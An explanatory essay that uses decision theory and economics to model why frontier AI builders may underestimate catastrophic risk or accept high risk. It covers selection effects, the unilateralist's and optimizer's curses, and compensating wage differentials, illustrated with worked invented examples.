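# Why people who fear catastrophe and people who do not both build frontier AI: low risk estimates and high risk appetite

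## Two different reasons to build a technology that might cause catastrophe

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A small number of companies build most of these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, some of them inside those companies, think the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of human civilisation, up to extinction. Others at the same companies think this is very unlikely, and people in both groups are building the technology.

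People who build frontier AI chose that work, which makes them an unusual group. Social scientists speak of self-selection when people sort themselves into a group by their own traits, so that the group no longer resembles the population it came from. Few roofers are afraid of heights, even if no employer ever screened for it. In the economics of occupational choice, which explains who takes which job, each person compares the available jobs by their own beliefs and tastes and takes the one that comes out best. So one roofer may take the job because she thinks falls are rare, and another because he knows exactly how often roofers fall and thinks the pay is worth it. Someone watching them work couldn't tell which reason each had. People can come to frontier AI for the same two reasons, but its danger is a shared risk, meaning that it falls on everyone, including those who had no part in creating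 it.

Outsiders often doubt that anyone would build a technology they believed might kill them, and conclude that whoever builds it must think it safe. When AI industry figures signed a public warning about extinction, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked why they didn't just stop, and suggested that the warning was partly strategic. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing for a ban on superintelligent AI, asks why the builders seem to be acting against their own interests, since they would die along with everyone else.

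### The entry rule

A little algebra helps. Let p be a person's risk estimate, the probability they give to catastrophe if the technology is built. Let G be what they gain if all goes well and L what they lose if catastrophe comes, both compared with not building. G and L stand for how much the person cares about each outcome, so they can take in money, fame, cured diseases, the person's own death and everyone else's. The person builds when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

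(1 − p)G > pL

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives

p < G/(G + L) = t

The acceptance threshold t is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the person would still build. It depends only on the ratio of L to G. Someone who finds catastrophe nine times as bad as success is good has a threshold of 10%, and someone who finds it ninety-nine times as bad has a threshold of 1%.

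People can therefore pass the test for building either because they think the risk is low (a low p, the low-estimate channel) or because they would accept a high risk (a high t, the risk-appetite channel), whatever their reason for accepting it.

Under the rule, building is a single yes-or-no decision, and one person's choice settles whether the technology exists. Real researchers may see their position differently. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an engineer who expects everyone to die but thinks her own work barely changes the odds, while she gets the salary and status only if she joins. For her, L is only the harm that her joining adds, which may be close to zero, so her threshold rises towards 100%.

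Three invented people, who serve purely as an illustration, show how the two channels differ.

| | Risk estimate p | Loss L | Threshold t | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 19G | 5% | builds |
| Ben | 20% | 2G | 33% | builds |
| Cal | 20% | 19G | 5% | declines |

Ann expects a gain of 0.80G (0.99G − 0.19G), and Ben expects a gain of 0.40G (0.80G − 0.40G). Cal, who shares Ben's estimate and Ann's threshold, expects a loss of 3.00G (0.80G − 3.80G) and stays out.

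Ben sincerely gives catastrophe a one-in-five chance, and he can build the technology without contradicting himself. His decision to build it is evidence only that he finds the risk acceptable. The objection that builders must think the technology safe confuses accepting a risk with thinking it is low. Ben's estimate is not far-fetched. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

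*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers a way to defend the objection. It suggests that people who quote such numbers may not believe them in the way one believes in looking before crossing a street, in which case they act on a lower p than they state. That may well be true of some of them, but given the entry rule, we don't need to assume it of anyone.

Fairly ordinary economic assumptions can produce Ben's threshold. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when a planner who cares about everybody's welfare should adopt an AI that speeds up growth but kills everyone with probability δ. Suppose welfare is U₀ without the AI, U₁ with it if people survive, and zero after extinction. The planner adopts the AI when U₀ < (1 − δ)U₁, which means δ must be below 1 − U₀/U₁. With G = U₁ − U₀ and L = U₀, this cut-off equals G/(G + L).

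Jones then supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year without changing death rates, and he varies the planner's risk aversion, the tendency to prefer a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff. When risk aversion is mild (a coefficient of about 1), each doubling of consumption adds about the same satisfaction, and the cut-off is 35%. The cut-off falls to 4.9% at a coefficient of 2 and to 1.9% at 3. The first figure is close to Ben's threshold and the second to Ann's, so in Jones's model a difference in risk aversion is enough to explain the gap between them.

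Some people state their threshold. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number a person's "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Under the entry rule, Aaronson's L is therefore 49 times his G. Häggström warns that if a developer accepts a 2% risk for one new model and another 2% for the next, and rivals do the same, the risks accumulate, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. (If the risks are independent, this happens at the thirty-fifth release.) So p and t have to refer to the same thing, which in the entry rule is the whole venture.

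### What a choice gives away

An observer who sees only that Ann and Ben both build cannot tell which of them has the low risk estimate and which has the high risk appetite. The observer can infer only that each person's estimate of the risk, p, is below the highest risk that person will accept, t, and many different pairs of numbers fit that condition.

Economists have met this difficulty in many other settings. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues that many different combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same observed choices, and that economists have usually avoided the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have interpreted as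 a preference for fairness.

Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money, and three care equally about both players' payoffs. Within each group, the proposers hold different beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept offers of various sizes. He works out the best offer for each type, and four of the six offer exactly half. Two of those four are selfish and offer half because they think a smaller offer is too likely to be rejected.

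His other example is closer to occupational choice. Economists who study why young people go to college, or choose one subject over another, have to assume something about what students expect to earn afterwards. Suppose students ignore their own ability when they estimate those earnings, but the researcher assumes they take it into account. That mistake about beliefs may lead the researcher to draw a false conclusion about preferences from the enrolment figures, namely that students don't care about the financial return to schooling at all.

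An observer of AI companies can make that mistake in either direction. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, and assumes everyone at the companies knows this, will think Ann is willing to accept that risk, while someone who assumes no sane person would accept more than 5% will conclude that Ben thinks the technology is safe.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities. Honest answers from AI builders would help, but they would reveal more about some builders' thresholds than others'. If Ben reports 20% and builds, his threshold must be above 20%, which is informative. If Ann reports 1% and builds, her threshold could be anything above 1%, so she might be as cautious as Cal or as bold as Ben. To find out, someone would also have to ask her at what risk she would stop.

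### Errors of fact and differences of preference

Suppose the true risk is 20% and all three learn it. Ann stops because her expected result has gone from a gain of 0.80G to a loss of 3.00G. By her own standards, she should never have started. Ben continues because he already believed the risk was 20%, and Cal still declines.

Ann's low estimate was factually wrong. In reality nobody can tell her the true figure, because, as Häggström says, no reliable probabilities exist for the release of new AI models. But her estimate can still be wrong, and evidence could in principle change it. Ben's high threshold is a preference. It reflects how much he wants the good outcome compared with how much he dreads the bad one, so a better estimate of the risk would not change it.

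Ben still responds to evidence, since he too would have stopped if the true risk had turned out to be 40%. A simpler model in Jones's paper shows this sensitivity to risk more starkly. A planner with mild risk aversion can run an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year at a 1% annual risk of ending the world. The best plan is to run it for forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but if the annual risk is 2%, the best plan is never to switch it on.

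The line between fact and preference is also less clean than the example makes it look, because G depends partly on beliefs about what success would bring. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have on average 40 years left, and that a superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by undoing ageing. Launching it then raises life expectancy so long as the risk of universal death is below 97%. If the technology would bring only 20 extra years, the same arithmetic gives a limit of 33%, which is Ben's threshold: forty years to lose, twenty to gain. Two people with identical values could stand that far apart because they disagree about medicine. In Jones's model, likewise, the planner whose cut-off was 4.9% accepts 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Some of what passes for an appetite for risk may really be optimism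 about the prize. (Ann, Ben and Cal agree about the prize, so their thresholds differ by preference alone.)

People who agree on every fact could still disagree, above all about whose lives count. Bostrom's calculation includes only people who already exist. Jones finds that if a planner values the distant future almost as much as the present, and AI does not lower death rates, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, even if the reward is unlimited consumption.

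Cal disagrees with Ann about how large the risk is, and they would make the same choice if they shared an estimate. He agrees with Ben about the risk but objects that Ben applies a 33% threshold to a danger Cal must also bear, which puts Cal in a gamble he has already turned down. A law that made builders liable for harm would also affect Ben's calculation more than Ann's, because he multiplies any addition to L by 20% and she multiplies it by only 1%.

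Häggström develops Cal's complaint by imagining a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström concedes that individual consent can't be the standard, because no large engineering project could go ahead if every person held a veto, and he argues for democratic consent instead.

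Bostrom's paper offers grounds for a reply. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and on his account forgoing superintelligence is risky too. If Cal could enforce his 5%, he would be deciding for Ben and for people who are dying now and might gladly take the odds. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The reply has some force against a simple appeal to consent, since nobody has agreed to the deaths that come with waiting either, but it doesn't give Ben the right to decide for everyone.

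*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate on society's behalf in exchange for much faster growth, but there is little reason to expect builders to share that threshold. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones similarly worries that the entrepreneurs designing these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so be more willing to take the gamble.

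## How low risk estimates select the builders

Builders can take on more risk than they would knowingly accept, even if none of them has an unusual appetite for risk. Suppose everyone who could build frontier AI has Ann's threshold of 5%, and everyone estimates the risk honestly and with equal skill. The people who build will still, on average, underestimate the risk.

Each person's estimate is the true risk plus an error. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors cancel out across everyone who estimates the risk. The entry rule then admits only people whose estimate is below 5%. Overestimating the risk tends to keep a person out and underestimating it tends to let her in, so the people who get in underestimate the risk on average. The rule produces this bias without making anyone less careful, because it keeps out the people whose errors would have balanced theirs.

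### A worked example in log-odds

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, make the size of this effect easy to calculate. Unlike probabilities, which can't go below zero, they can take any value, so errors in log-odds can be symmetrical. In this invented example, the true risk is 10%, which means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of ln(1/9) = −2.20. Each person's estimate, in log-odds, is −2.20 plus a random error from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of people then put the risk between 4% and 23%.

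If the true risk is 10% and the threshold for building is 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, a person builds when her error is below about −0.75, which happens to 23% of people. Their errors average −1.33, so their estimates average −3.52 in log-odds, which converts back to about 2.9%. Because the true risk is above the threshold, all of them should have stayed out by their own standards.

Selection biases builders' risk estimates downward even when building is the right choice. If the true risk were 3%, 70% of people would build, and they would be right to, but these builders' average estimate would be about 1.9%.

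If any single actor can go ahead alone, the actor with the lowest risk estimate decides whether anyone does. The lowest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.54. In log-odds, the lowest of ten estimates therefore averages −2.20 − 1.54 = −3.74, or about 2.3%, less than a quarter of the real risk of 10%. With more actors, the lowest estimate falls even further below the real risk on average.

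| Number of actors | Average error of the lowest estimate | Lowest estimate | Chance that someone is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | −0.56 | 5.9% | 40% |
| 5 | −1.16 | 3.4% | 72% |
| 10 | −1.54 | 2.3% | 92% |
| 100 | −2.51 | 0.9% | over 99% |

These figures depend on how noisy the estimates are and on whether people err independently. With half the noise, the lowest of ten estimates would average 4.9%. People who work on AI read the same papers and talk to each other, so they probably share many errors. If half the variance were common to all ten, the lowest estimate would average 3.6%.

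But real experts disagree far more than the people in this example. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. To the extent that this spread is error, the most optimistic actors could be further from the truth than those in the table.

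### The unilateralist's curse

The last column of the table shows a version of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the curse for any venture that one member of a group can start without the others. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

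In their model, a venture has a true value V to the world, which may be negative. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error and goes ahead if the total is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. When V is negative, an agent correctly holds back if her error is below −V, which has probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

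1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent goes ahead wrongly 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the decision depends on the highest estimate of the venture's value, and that estimate gets worse as the group grows. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, holds that a group's collective judgement improves as it grows if each member is more likely right than wrong and errs independently. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, but the collective judgement has no influence in their model.

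Every agent in the model wants only the common good, and the agents differ only in how they judge the venture. In the terms of the entry rule, they share G and L, and therefore the threshold t, but each acts on her own p. The curse therefore works through low risk estimates and not through risk appetite, though an agent can also go wrong by overrating the prize, since the error is in the value of the whole venture. This makes the result stronger in one way, because the harm requires no greed or recklessness. But it also means the model doesn't apply to everyone who acts alone. Ben, who puts the risk at 20% and accepts up to 33%, may build when nobody else would, even if he has misjudged nothing.

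The model also assumes that the venture is worth the same whoever undertakes it, and many AI developers would deny that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" more loosely, for companies that rush to build first because each trusts its own safety measures more than its rivals'. It cites Dario Amodei as a leader who reasons this way. Such a company may estimate that the risk from AI in general is high but the risk from its own AI is low, and it meets the entry rule because of the low estimate.

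### Why each company may think itself the safest

The unilateralist's curse most closely resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Several people bid for something that is worth the same to all of them, and each has to guess its value. Even if the guesses are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the person who made it wins and overpays. The winner bears that loss herself, and a firm that keeps overpaying will learn or go bankrupt. But when a builder misjudges a shared risk, most of the loss falls on other people, and after a catastrophe there may be no chance to try again.

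Something similar happens when one person chooses between several options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who take their estimates at face value and pick the best-looking option should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate was unbiased. In their example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. Someone who compares three careers, or three plans for making AI safe, faces the same problem.

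In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen applies this to whole groups of people. He considers rational agents with different priors, meaning different beliefs before they see any evidence. Agents pick the action they think most likely to succeed, and they are more likely to pick an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. So they tend to be too optimistic about their own choices, and an unexpectedly large share of them believe they will outperform everyone else.

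An invented example shows how this could work for AI. Three companies can choose from safety methods A, B and C, each of which really leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe. The companies estimate the risks as follows.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| Second company | 17% | 3% | 10% |
| Third company | 10% | 17% | 3% |

Every row and column averages 10%, so the assessments aren't biased overall for any company or method. But the first company adopts method A, the second B and the third C. Each now believes that its own risk is 3% and that its rivals' risks are 10% and 17%. All three would pass a 5% threshold, and each could sincerely say that the world is safer if it gets there first.

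In the unilateralist's curse, the agents all judge the same venture, and the most optimistic one acts. In Van den Steen's model, nearly everyone can be too optimistic, because each person judges the option they chose. His model fits the situation that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes better than the original curse does, and it doesn't assume that anyone is vain.

Experience may not correct the error quickly. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version of the argument, finds that such agents credit their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck more than an outsider would, which slows their learning. A company in this position could release several models without harm, take that as proof that its method works, and attribute a near miss to chance. The model can't establish whether AI companies do this, which is an empirical question.

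### Whether rational actors would hold back

A careful bidder who knows about the winner's curse bids less than she thinks the object is worth. A careful builder could make a similar correction, and the argument for it comes from game theory. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses juries that must be unanimous to convict. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If she assumes they do, she has reason to think they saw evidence of guilt, and she may vote to convict even though her own evidence points to innocence.

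A would-be builder can reason in the same way. The technology's existence depends on her decision only if everyone else declines, and if they have all declined, they probably saw something worrying.

In a simple example, any one of fifteen actors can launch a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each receives a private sign, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their own signs, a bad project goes ahead unless all fifteen signs are correct, so it has a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁵) of going ahead. But the choice of an actor with a favourable sign matters only if the other fourteen all saw unfavourable signs. Her sign cancels one of theirs, and each of the remaining thirteen triples the odds that the project is bad (75% to 25%). Those odds are therefore 3¹³ to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1, so she should hold back.

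This reasoning can't be the whole answer, because if everyone follows it, everyone holds back regardless of what they saw. She then learns nothing about the project from their restraint, and should trust her own sign after all. The solution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. With these numbers, an actor who sees a favourable sign goes ahead about 15% of the time, and one who sees an unfavourable sign never does. A bad project then goes ahead 43% of the time and a good one is missed 18% of the time. Foresight removes more than half of the danger, but what remains is still very high.

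Bostrom and colleagues accept that rational agents would correct for the curse. They calculate the best threshold for acting when the venture's true value and the agents' errors are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A single agent should act if it estimates the value at anything above zero, but two agents should each act only above 0.54, and four only above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations, which is one reason they propose a principle of conformity, under which agents hold back when others disagree.

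The evidence on real people is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that in laboratory groups of three and six, a large fraction of jurors under the unanimity rule voted to convict against their own information. This was roughly what the theory predicts, although the theory predicted the verdicts less well. But *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose and seemed unaware that overestimating an option makes people more likely to choose it.

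In AI, actors don't have to guess at other people's views in this way, because many researchers have published their estimates. In the log-odds example, the average of all ten estimates would usually fall between 7% and 13%, close to the true 10%. Ann could therefore correct most of her error by giving other people's estimates the same weight as her own. She won't do so if she thinks the others are less well informed, or if, like Van den Steen's agents, she starts from different beliefs.

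The argument from juries also does little to persuade a builder who is sure that someone else will build AI anyway, because it depends on imagining that everyone else has declined. For her the useful comparison is between her AI and her rivals', and the three invented companies made their mistake in that comparison.

### Whether history favours people who act alone

Another reply is that the curse exists but probably does little harm. Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds others, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz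 Semmelweis. It argues that conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the old pressure to conform may have weakened in science, where prizes now go to whoever is first and most original. They add that the curse could be real and still have done good overall by offsetting too much deference.

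Several of the examples also don't fit the model. A commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that Ellsberg's colleagues were involved in what the papers revealed, so he and they probably had different aims, not just different judgements. The mismatch is clearer for Schindler and Tubman, whose opponents wanted something else entirely. Their cases are evidence that individuals should sometimes defy bad institutions, but we can learn little from them about a group of well-meaning people who disagree about a risk.

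Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) better explains when the historical record is a good guide. A researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule should usually pass it on even if she has probably overrated it, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, a market economy benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas most people think worthless, even though most of those ideas fail. In such cases, other people find the mistake before it does much damage. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories.

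The record of people acting alone can only include ventures that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to ventures that humanity might not survive. The good done by a hundred successful mavericks could outweigh the harm done by one Thomas Austin, but it couldn't outweigh a mistake that killed everyone.

### Founders, recruits and people who stay

The founder of an AI company comes closest to the lone actor in the model. Many people could try to start such a company, few do, and the lowest risk estimates in a large pool can be very low. Founders need investors, engineers and computer chips, so other people have to agree with them. This gives limited protection against one person's error, because a founder can approach hundreds of people and needs only the ones who say yes, and those people have passed a similar cut-off.

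Recruits face a different choice from founders, because the company already exists. A recruit who counts only the harm her own work adds, like the engineer in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, can join with almost any estimate of the overall danger. Selection by low estimates should therefore be weaker among ordinary staff than among founders, unless staff feel responsible for what the whole company does. Where this selection does occur, it may affect which company recruits choose more than whether they join one. Van den Steen's mechanism would then give each company a staff that overrates its safety.

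Resignations also filter out people with high risk estimates. A company might have ten employees who each hold themselves responsible for the whole venture and would resign if they put its risk above 5%. Five put the risk at 1% and five at 4%, so the average is 2.5%. After an alarming incident, everyone's estimate doubles, and the five now at 8% resign. The remaining five average 2%, which is lower than the average before the incident, although everyone became more worried. An outsider who tracked only the company's average would think the incident had reassured the staff.

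Bostrom and colleagues tell the story of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which on their account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The work continued with people who had not reached his conclusion or did not think it a reason to leave.

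The same filter would skew a vote among the people who are able to build. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people can't undertake a venture because they judged it a bad idea and stopped acquiring the means. If the leading AI companies voted on whether to continue, the vote would exclude nearly everyone whose estimate of the risk had kept them from founding or joining one.

### Pessimists select themselves too

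People who think AI is dangerous have their own reason to change careers. AI safety work, which is research into preventing AI systems from causing harm, is worth more to someone who thinks catastrophe is likely than to someone who thinks it almost impossible. So a person joins safety work only if her risk estimate is high enough, which is the opposite of the entry rule for building AI.

In the log-odds example, where the true risk is 10%, suppose that people who put the risk above 20% go into safety work. They make up about 21% of people, and their average estimate is about 31%. The builders, who all put the risk below 5%, average 2.9%. The safety workers' average is more than ten times the builders', even though everyone drew an estimate from the same unbiased distribution and nobody has changed theirs since.

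The midpoint of the two camps' averages in log-odds is about 10%, which matches the true risk only because the two cut-offs are almost equally far from it. If people entered safety work at 10% instead of 20%, their average would be about 20% and the midpoint about 8%. Outside this invented example, nobody knows where the cut-offs are, so nobody can recover the true risk by averaging the two camps. People in neither camp are not a representative sample either, since the most and least worried may already have joined one of the camps.

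In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, people in industry agreed more than safety researchers did that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, as expected. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Academics were much closer to industry than to the safety researchers, which suggests, if anything, that selection into safety work is stronger than selection into industry. But only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The industry group also covered AI engineers and researchers in general, so few of them may have been building frontier systems.

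The survey also can't show whether people's opinions came before their jobs. The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety concepts, so some safety researchers may have become worried by studying the subject, and some engineers may be calm because they haven't studied it. Both groups also have money and reputations that depend on their opinions, and people may persuade themselves of a view after they join. To isolate the effect of selection, a researcher would have to record people's risk estimates before they chose a career and then track which careers they chose.

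## How willingness to accept a known risk selects the builders

People who agree about the odds can still choose different jobs. Kihlstrom and Laffont (1979) built the standard economic model of this in *A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion*. Anyone in the model can start a firm, every firm has the same chances, and people differ only in their risk aversion. Each person chooses between the uncertain profit from a firm and a certain wage. The more risk-averse people are, the lower the wage they would accept in place of the profit. So at any given market wage, the least risk-averse people start firms and the most risk-averse people work for them.

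In an invented example, four people each have $40,000 in savings. Each could start a firm with one employee and, after paying wages, earn either $120,000 or nothing, with equal probability. An owner would end the year with either $160,000 or $40,000. Fay, whose coefficient of risk aversion is 1, values money by its logarithm, so she values this gamble as much as having the geometric mean of the two amounts for certain, which is √(160,000 × 40,000) = $80,000. Since she already has $40,000, she would be equally happy with the firm or a guaranteed wage of $40,000.

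| | Coefficient of risk aversion | Wage as good as owning a firm | Choice when jobs pay $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 0 | $60,000 | starts a firm |
| Eli | 0.5 | $50,000 | starts a firm |
| Fay | 1 | $40,000 | takes a job |
| Gus | 2 | $24,000 | takes a job |

Dee and Eli each need one employee, and Fay and Gus fill the two jobs. All four estimate a 50% chance of failure, though someone who saw only their choices might think Dee and Eli are optimists.

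Such an economy would still have entrepreneurs if everyone in it became more cautious. More people would look for jobs and owners would hire fewer of them, so wages would fall until enough people found it worth starting a firm. Kihlstrom and Laffont's proof of this assumed that all entrepreneurs were identical, which removed the sorting that made the model interesting. Feng and Rauch (2015) proved it without that assumption in *The Impact of Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion on Wages in General Equilibrium*. They also point to a rival model by Robert Lucas, in which the most talented managers run the firms and risk aversion plays no part. Talent may well sort people into frontier AI too, and we could not infer their p or their t from it. According to *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014), it is still unsettled whether real entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant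 of risk.

### Extra pay for dangerous work

Economists explain who takes physically dangerous jobs in much the same way. A compensating wage differential is the extra pay that a dangerous or unpleasant job must offer to attract workers. Suppose roofing carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year. Jones uses a typical American value of $10 million for a statistical life. At that value, each roofer would want an extra $1,000 a year, which is $10 million divided by 10,000.

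That is an average, and workers differ. Three roofers might want an extra $300, $1,000 and $4,000 for the same risk. An employer who needs two of them has to offer an extra $1,000. The roofer who wanted only $300 gladly accepts, and the one who wanted $4,000 goes to work in a shop. So the job attracts people who mind the danger less, even if all three know the accident figures.

The extra pay also gives the employer a reason to buy harnesses. If they halve the risk, he can pay each roofer about $500 a year less.

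The pay differential can also be negative. Åstebro and colleagues note that many self-employed people seem to accept lower earnings because they enjoy the work or the independence. A researcher who finds frontier AI fascinating may similarly work on it for less than she could earn elsewhere.

### Why a shared risk needs no danger money

A roofer who becomes a shop assistant can no longer fall off a roof at work. An AI engineer who becomes a teacher can still die in an AI catastrophe. If her choice of job doesn't change the odds of one, her options look like this (the salaries are invented):

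| | If catastrophe comes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI job | she dies with everyone else | she lives and earns $500,000 a year |
| Teaching job | she dies with everyone else | she lives and earns $80,000 a year |

As far as an engineer's own money and safety go, the AI job is at least as good as the alternative whether or not a catastrophe happens. Risk aversion can't reverse that preference, because it matters only when a person has to give up something in one outcome to gain something in another. Even an extremely risk-averse engineer could therefore take the AI job while believing catastrophe more likely than not.

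The danger money a recruit would ask for depends on how much joining changes her own risk. If joining adds a one-in-a-million chance of death and she values her life at $10 million, she would ask for $10. If the catastrophe threatened only the company's staff, and they put its probability at 20%, each would ask for $2 million at the same rate. The real figure would probably be much higher, since few people would accept a 20% chance of death at the rate they accept for tiny risks. Because the risk falls on everyone, the company doesn't have to pay that money, and it saves nothing on wages by making its AI safer.

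The analogy with roofers therefore fails, but part of Kihlstrom and Laffont's model still applies. The founder of an AI company takes a business risk that her employees largely avoid, so founders may be more willing than average to risk their own money. That doesn't mean they are also more willing to risk everybody's lives, and the model doesn't cover whether the two go together. It implies that salaried staff are, if anything, more cautious about money than average.

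Some people would still refuse the job, or want much more money to take it, because they don't want to help endanger others, so who takes it depends more on conscience than on caution.

### What can raise a person's threshold

If ordinary caution doesn't keep people out, "risk appetite" has to cover more than tolerance for gambles. Under the entry rule, the acceptance threshold is t = G/(G + L). A person's threshold can be high because she tolerates gambles, values the upside very highly, or gives little weight to other people's losses.

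Tolerance for gambles concerns how a person turns outcomes into G and L. Bostrom offers a coin flip that either doubles your remaining lifespan or kills you, and supposes that few people would accept it. Someone who values every year of life equally would be indifferent, so their threshold is 50%. The threshold is lower if later years add less satisfaction than earlier ones, as they do for most people. Bostrom represents this decline with a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, which gives a threshold of about 40%. Loss aversion, or weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, also lowers the threshold. Counting lost years double reduces a 50% threshold to 33%.

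A person who hates gambling may still accept a gamble because the prize seems enormous. She may believe that AI will end disease and poverty, or badly want to understand how minds work. If success matters to her a quarter as much as catastrophe, she will accept up to a 20% risk of catastrophe. Success matters only a nineteenth as much to Ann and Cal, so they stop at 5%. The prize can also be private. Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons someone might want advanced AI sooner, and notes that people who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profits and glory.

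Giving little weight to other people needs slightly more algebra, because a person who ignores their losses will probably ignore their gains as well. Let w be the weight she gives to other people's outcomes relative to her own. In another invented example, she stands to gain 1 or lose 2 herself, and everyone else together stands to gain 10 or lose 190. Her threshold is then

t = (1 + 10w)/(1 + 10w + 2 + 190w)

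If she counts other people fully (w = 1), her threshold t is 5.4%. If she gives them a hundredth of that weight, it is 22%, and if she ignores them it is 33%. Her threshold rises only because the venture offers her more gain relative to loss than it offers them. If that ratio were the same for everyone, w would cancel out, and a completely selfish person would have the same threshold as someone who counted others fully.

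The proportions probably do differ. Builders receive profits and fame that other people don't, and a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from living, a loss that a selfish person doesn't count. This explains why *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors should accept more risk than humanity as a whole. A few people also doubt that human extinction would be much of a loss if AI carried on in our place. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton asking whether that would be so bad.

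In the standard laboratory test of risk appetite, people choose between lotteries and sure payments. The test measures tolerance for gambles with money, so someone who believes AI will abolish death, or someone who doesn't care what happens to strangers, might score normally.

### How much risk extra wealth or extra life could justify

Jones's growth model, which the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), shows how tolerance for gambles interacts with the size and kind of the prize. The cut-offs for extinction risk given earlier come from a larger set in the 2023 working paper:

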